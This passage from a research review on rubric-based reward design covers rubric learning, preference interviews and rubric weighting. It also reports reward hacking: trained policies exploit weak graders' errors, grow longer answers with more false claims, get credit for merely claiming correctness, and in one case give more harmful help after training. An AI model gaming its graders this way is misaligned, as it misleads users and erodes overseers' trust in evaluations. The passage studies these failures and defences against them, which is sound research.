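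Sodhi and colleagues mention two limits. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. More importantly, nobody has shown that editing the rubric corrects the trained policy. Deleting "even if minor inaccuracies" from the rubric does not change the reward model it describes. To test an edit, the designer would have to train a policy against a grader with the edited rubric, then check whether the policy became more accurate without getting worse in other ways. The researchers propose this experiment but did not run it.

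For now, ARGO is a way to find problems. It can help a designer decide whether to collect different data, retrain the reward model or add another reward.

### Asking the designer questions

ARGO looks for criteria in judgements people have already made. A designer without such judgements has to put the criteria into words, and may overlook cases that matter later. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

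Some participants spent five minutes answering questions from the model, which were yes-or-no questions, open questions or invented cases to judge. Others wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences, as one would when prompting a model. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 was used to predict their judgements from the interview or the paragraph.

Interviews gave better predictions than written prompts in 6 of 10 settings. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in every subject, although the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

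In the email task, the written descriptions on average made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than giving it no information, though this may have been noise. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A question about an unusual case can expose such a mistake before it becomes a rule.

Asking people questions might also change what they want, which would be a problem if people form their preferences when asked. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written prompts, and saw no such effect. But the interviews were short, and the topics were much simpler than a policy for a general assistant.

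Later work has trained models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a full user profile and remove information piece by piece. The model learns to ask the questions that would recover what was removed.

Answering questions can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing installation in two weeks.

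People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The assistant had followed their preference there, which may have made the whole paragraph look right.

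A designer who approves a rubric after a long interview could make the same mistake. It would be safer to have someone who took no part in the interview test the rubric on new outputs.

### What nobody wrote down

A policy may learn to satisfy the criteria without producing good work, however the designer arrived at them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied two causes separately. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

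To measure the first, they trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three leading AI models check the grader's decisions. The policy increasingly exploited a weak grader's errors. Early in medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

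Some errors of this kind are easy to reduce. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a grader gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct, so the researchers told the grader to quote the text that met each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates mistaken rewards, but acknowledges that rubrics make training depend strongly on the grader's quality.

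A better grader did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

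The way the rubrics were weighted may be one reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or padded. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The study doesn't prove that the uneven weighting caused these changes, and its judges were AI models, so people might have judged the answers differently.

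Omissions can affect safety too. Huang and colleagues did not mention safety in their instructions to the ten agents. After the second round of training, one model's score on a test of harmful help had risen from 2.6 to 24.5.

When a rubric omits something or is vague, the grader's own tendencies determine the score. For example, if a designer writes "gives useful advice", the grader decides what is useful. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bias towards long or flattering answers then enters the reward directly.

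Comparisons can capture qualities that nobody listed. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work that the researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Comparisons favoured the better work 67% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54% of the time. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. About three-quarters of the time, two pieces of different quality got the same mark on a given criterion, so the rubrics often didn't capture the difference between them.

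However, the better work was also longer. When the researchers reversed which piece was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment could be too severe, because longer legal work may be better if it covers more exceptions. Yang and colleagues also note that people can examine a rubric's score criterion by criterion, while a set of comparisons gives no such explanation.

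Written criteria and human comparisons work best as checks on each other. If raters prefer an output that scores badly on the rubric, the designer can ask them why and either add a criterion or conclude that the raters missed a flaw. Comparisons alone would not reveal this disagreement.

Researchers are also trying to make incomplete rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins, and describes another method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy never trains on the same list twice. Neither method guarantees that someone will think of a criterion the rubric lacks.

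Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, avoid writing a full list of criteria. Instead, a critic reads each output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside check then determines whether the critic is right. If it is, the critic earns a reward; otherwise, the writer does. On eight-sentence biographies, this produced slightly more accurate text than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks.

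This resembles the planner and critic from Leike's 2018 example, with a fact-checker or a test program in place of the person. It works because a date is either right or wrong. When the objection is that a legal brief is unpersuasive, no program can check it, so a person still has to decide whether it is sound.
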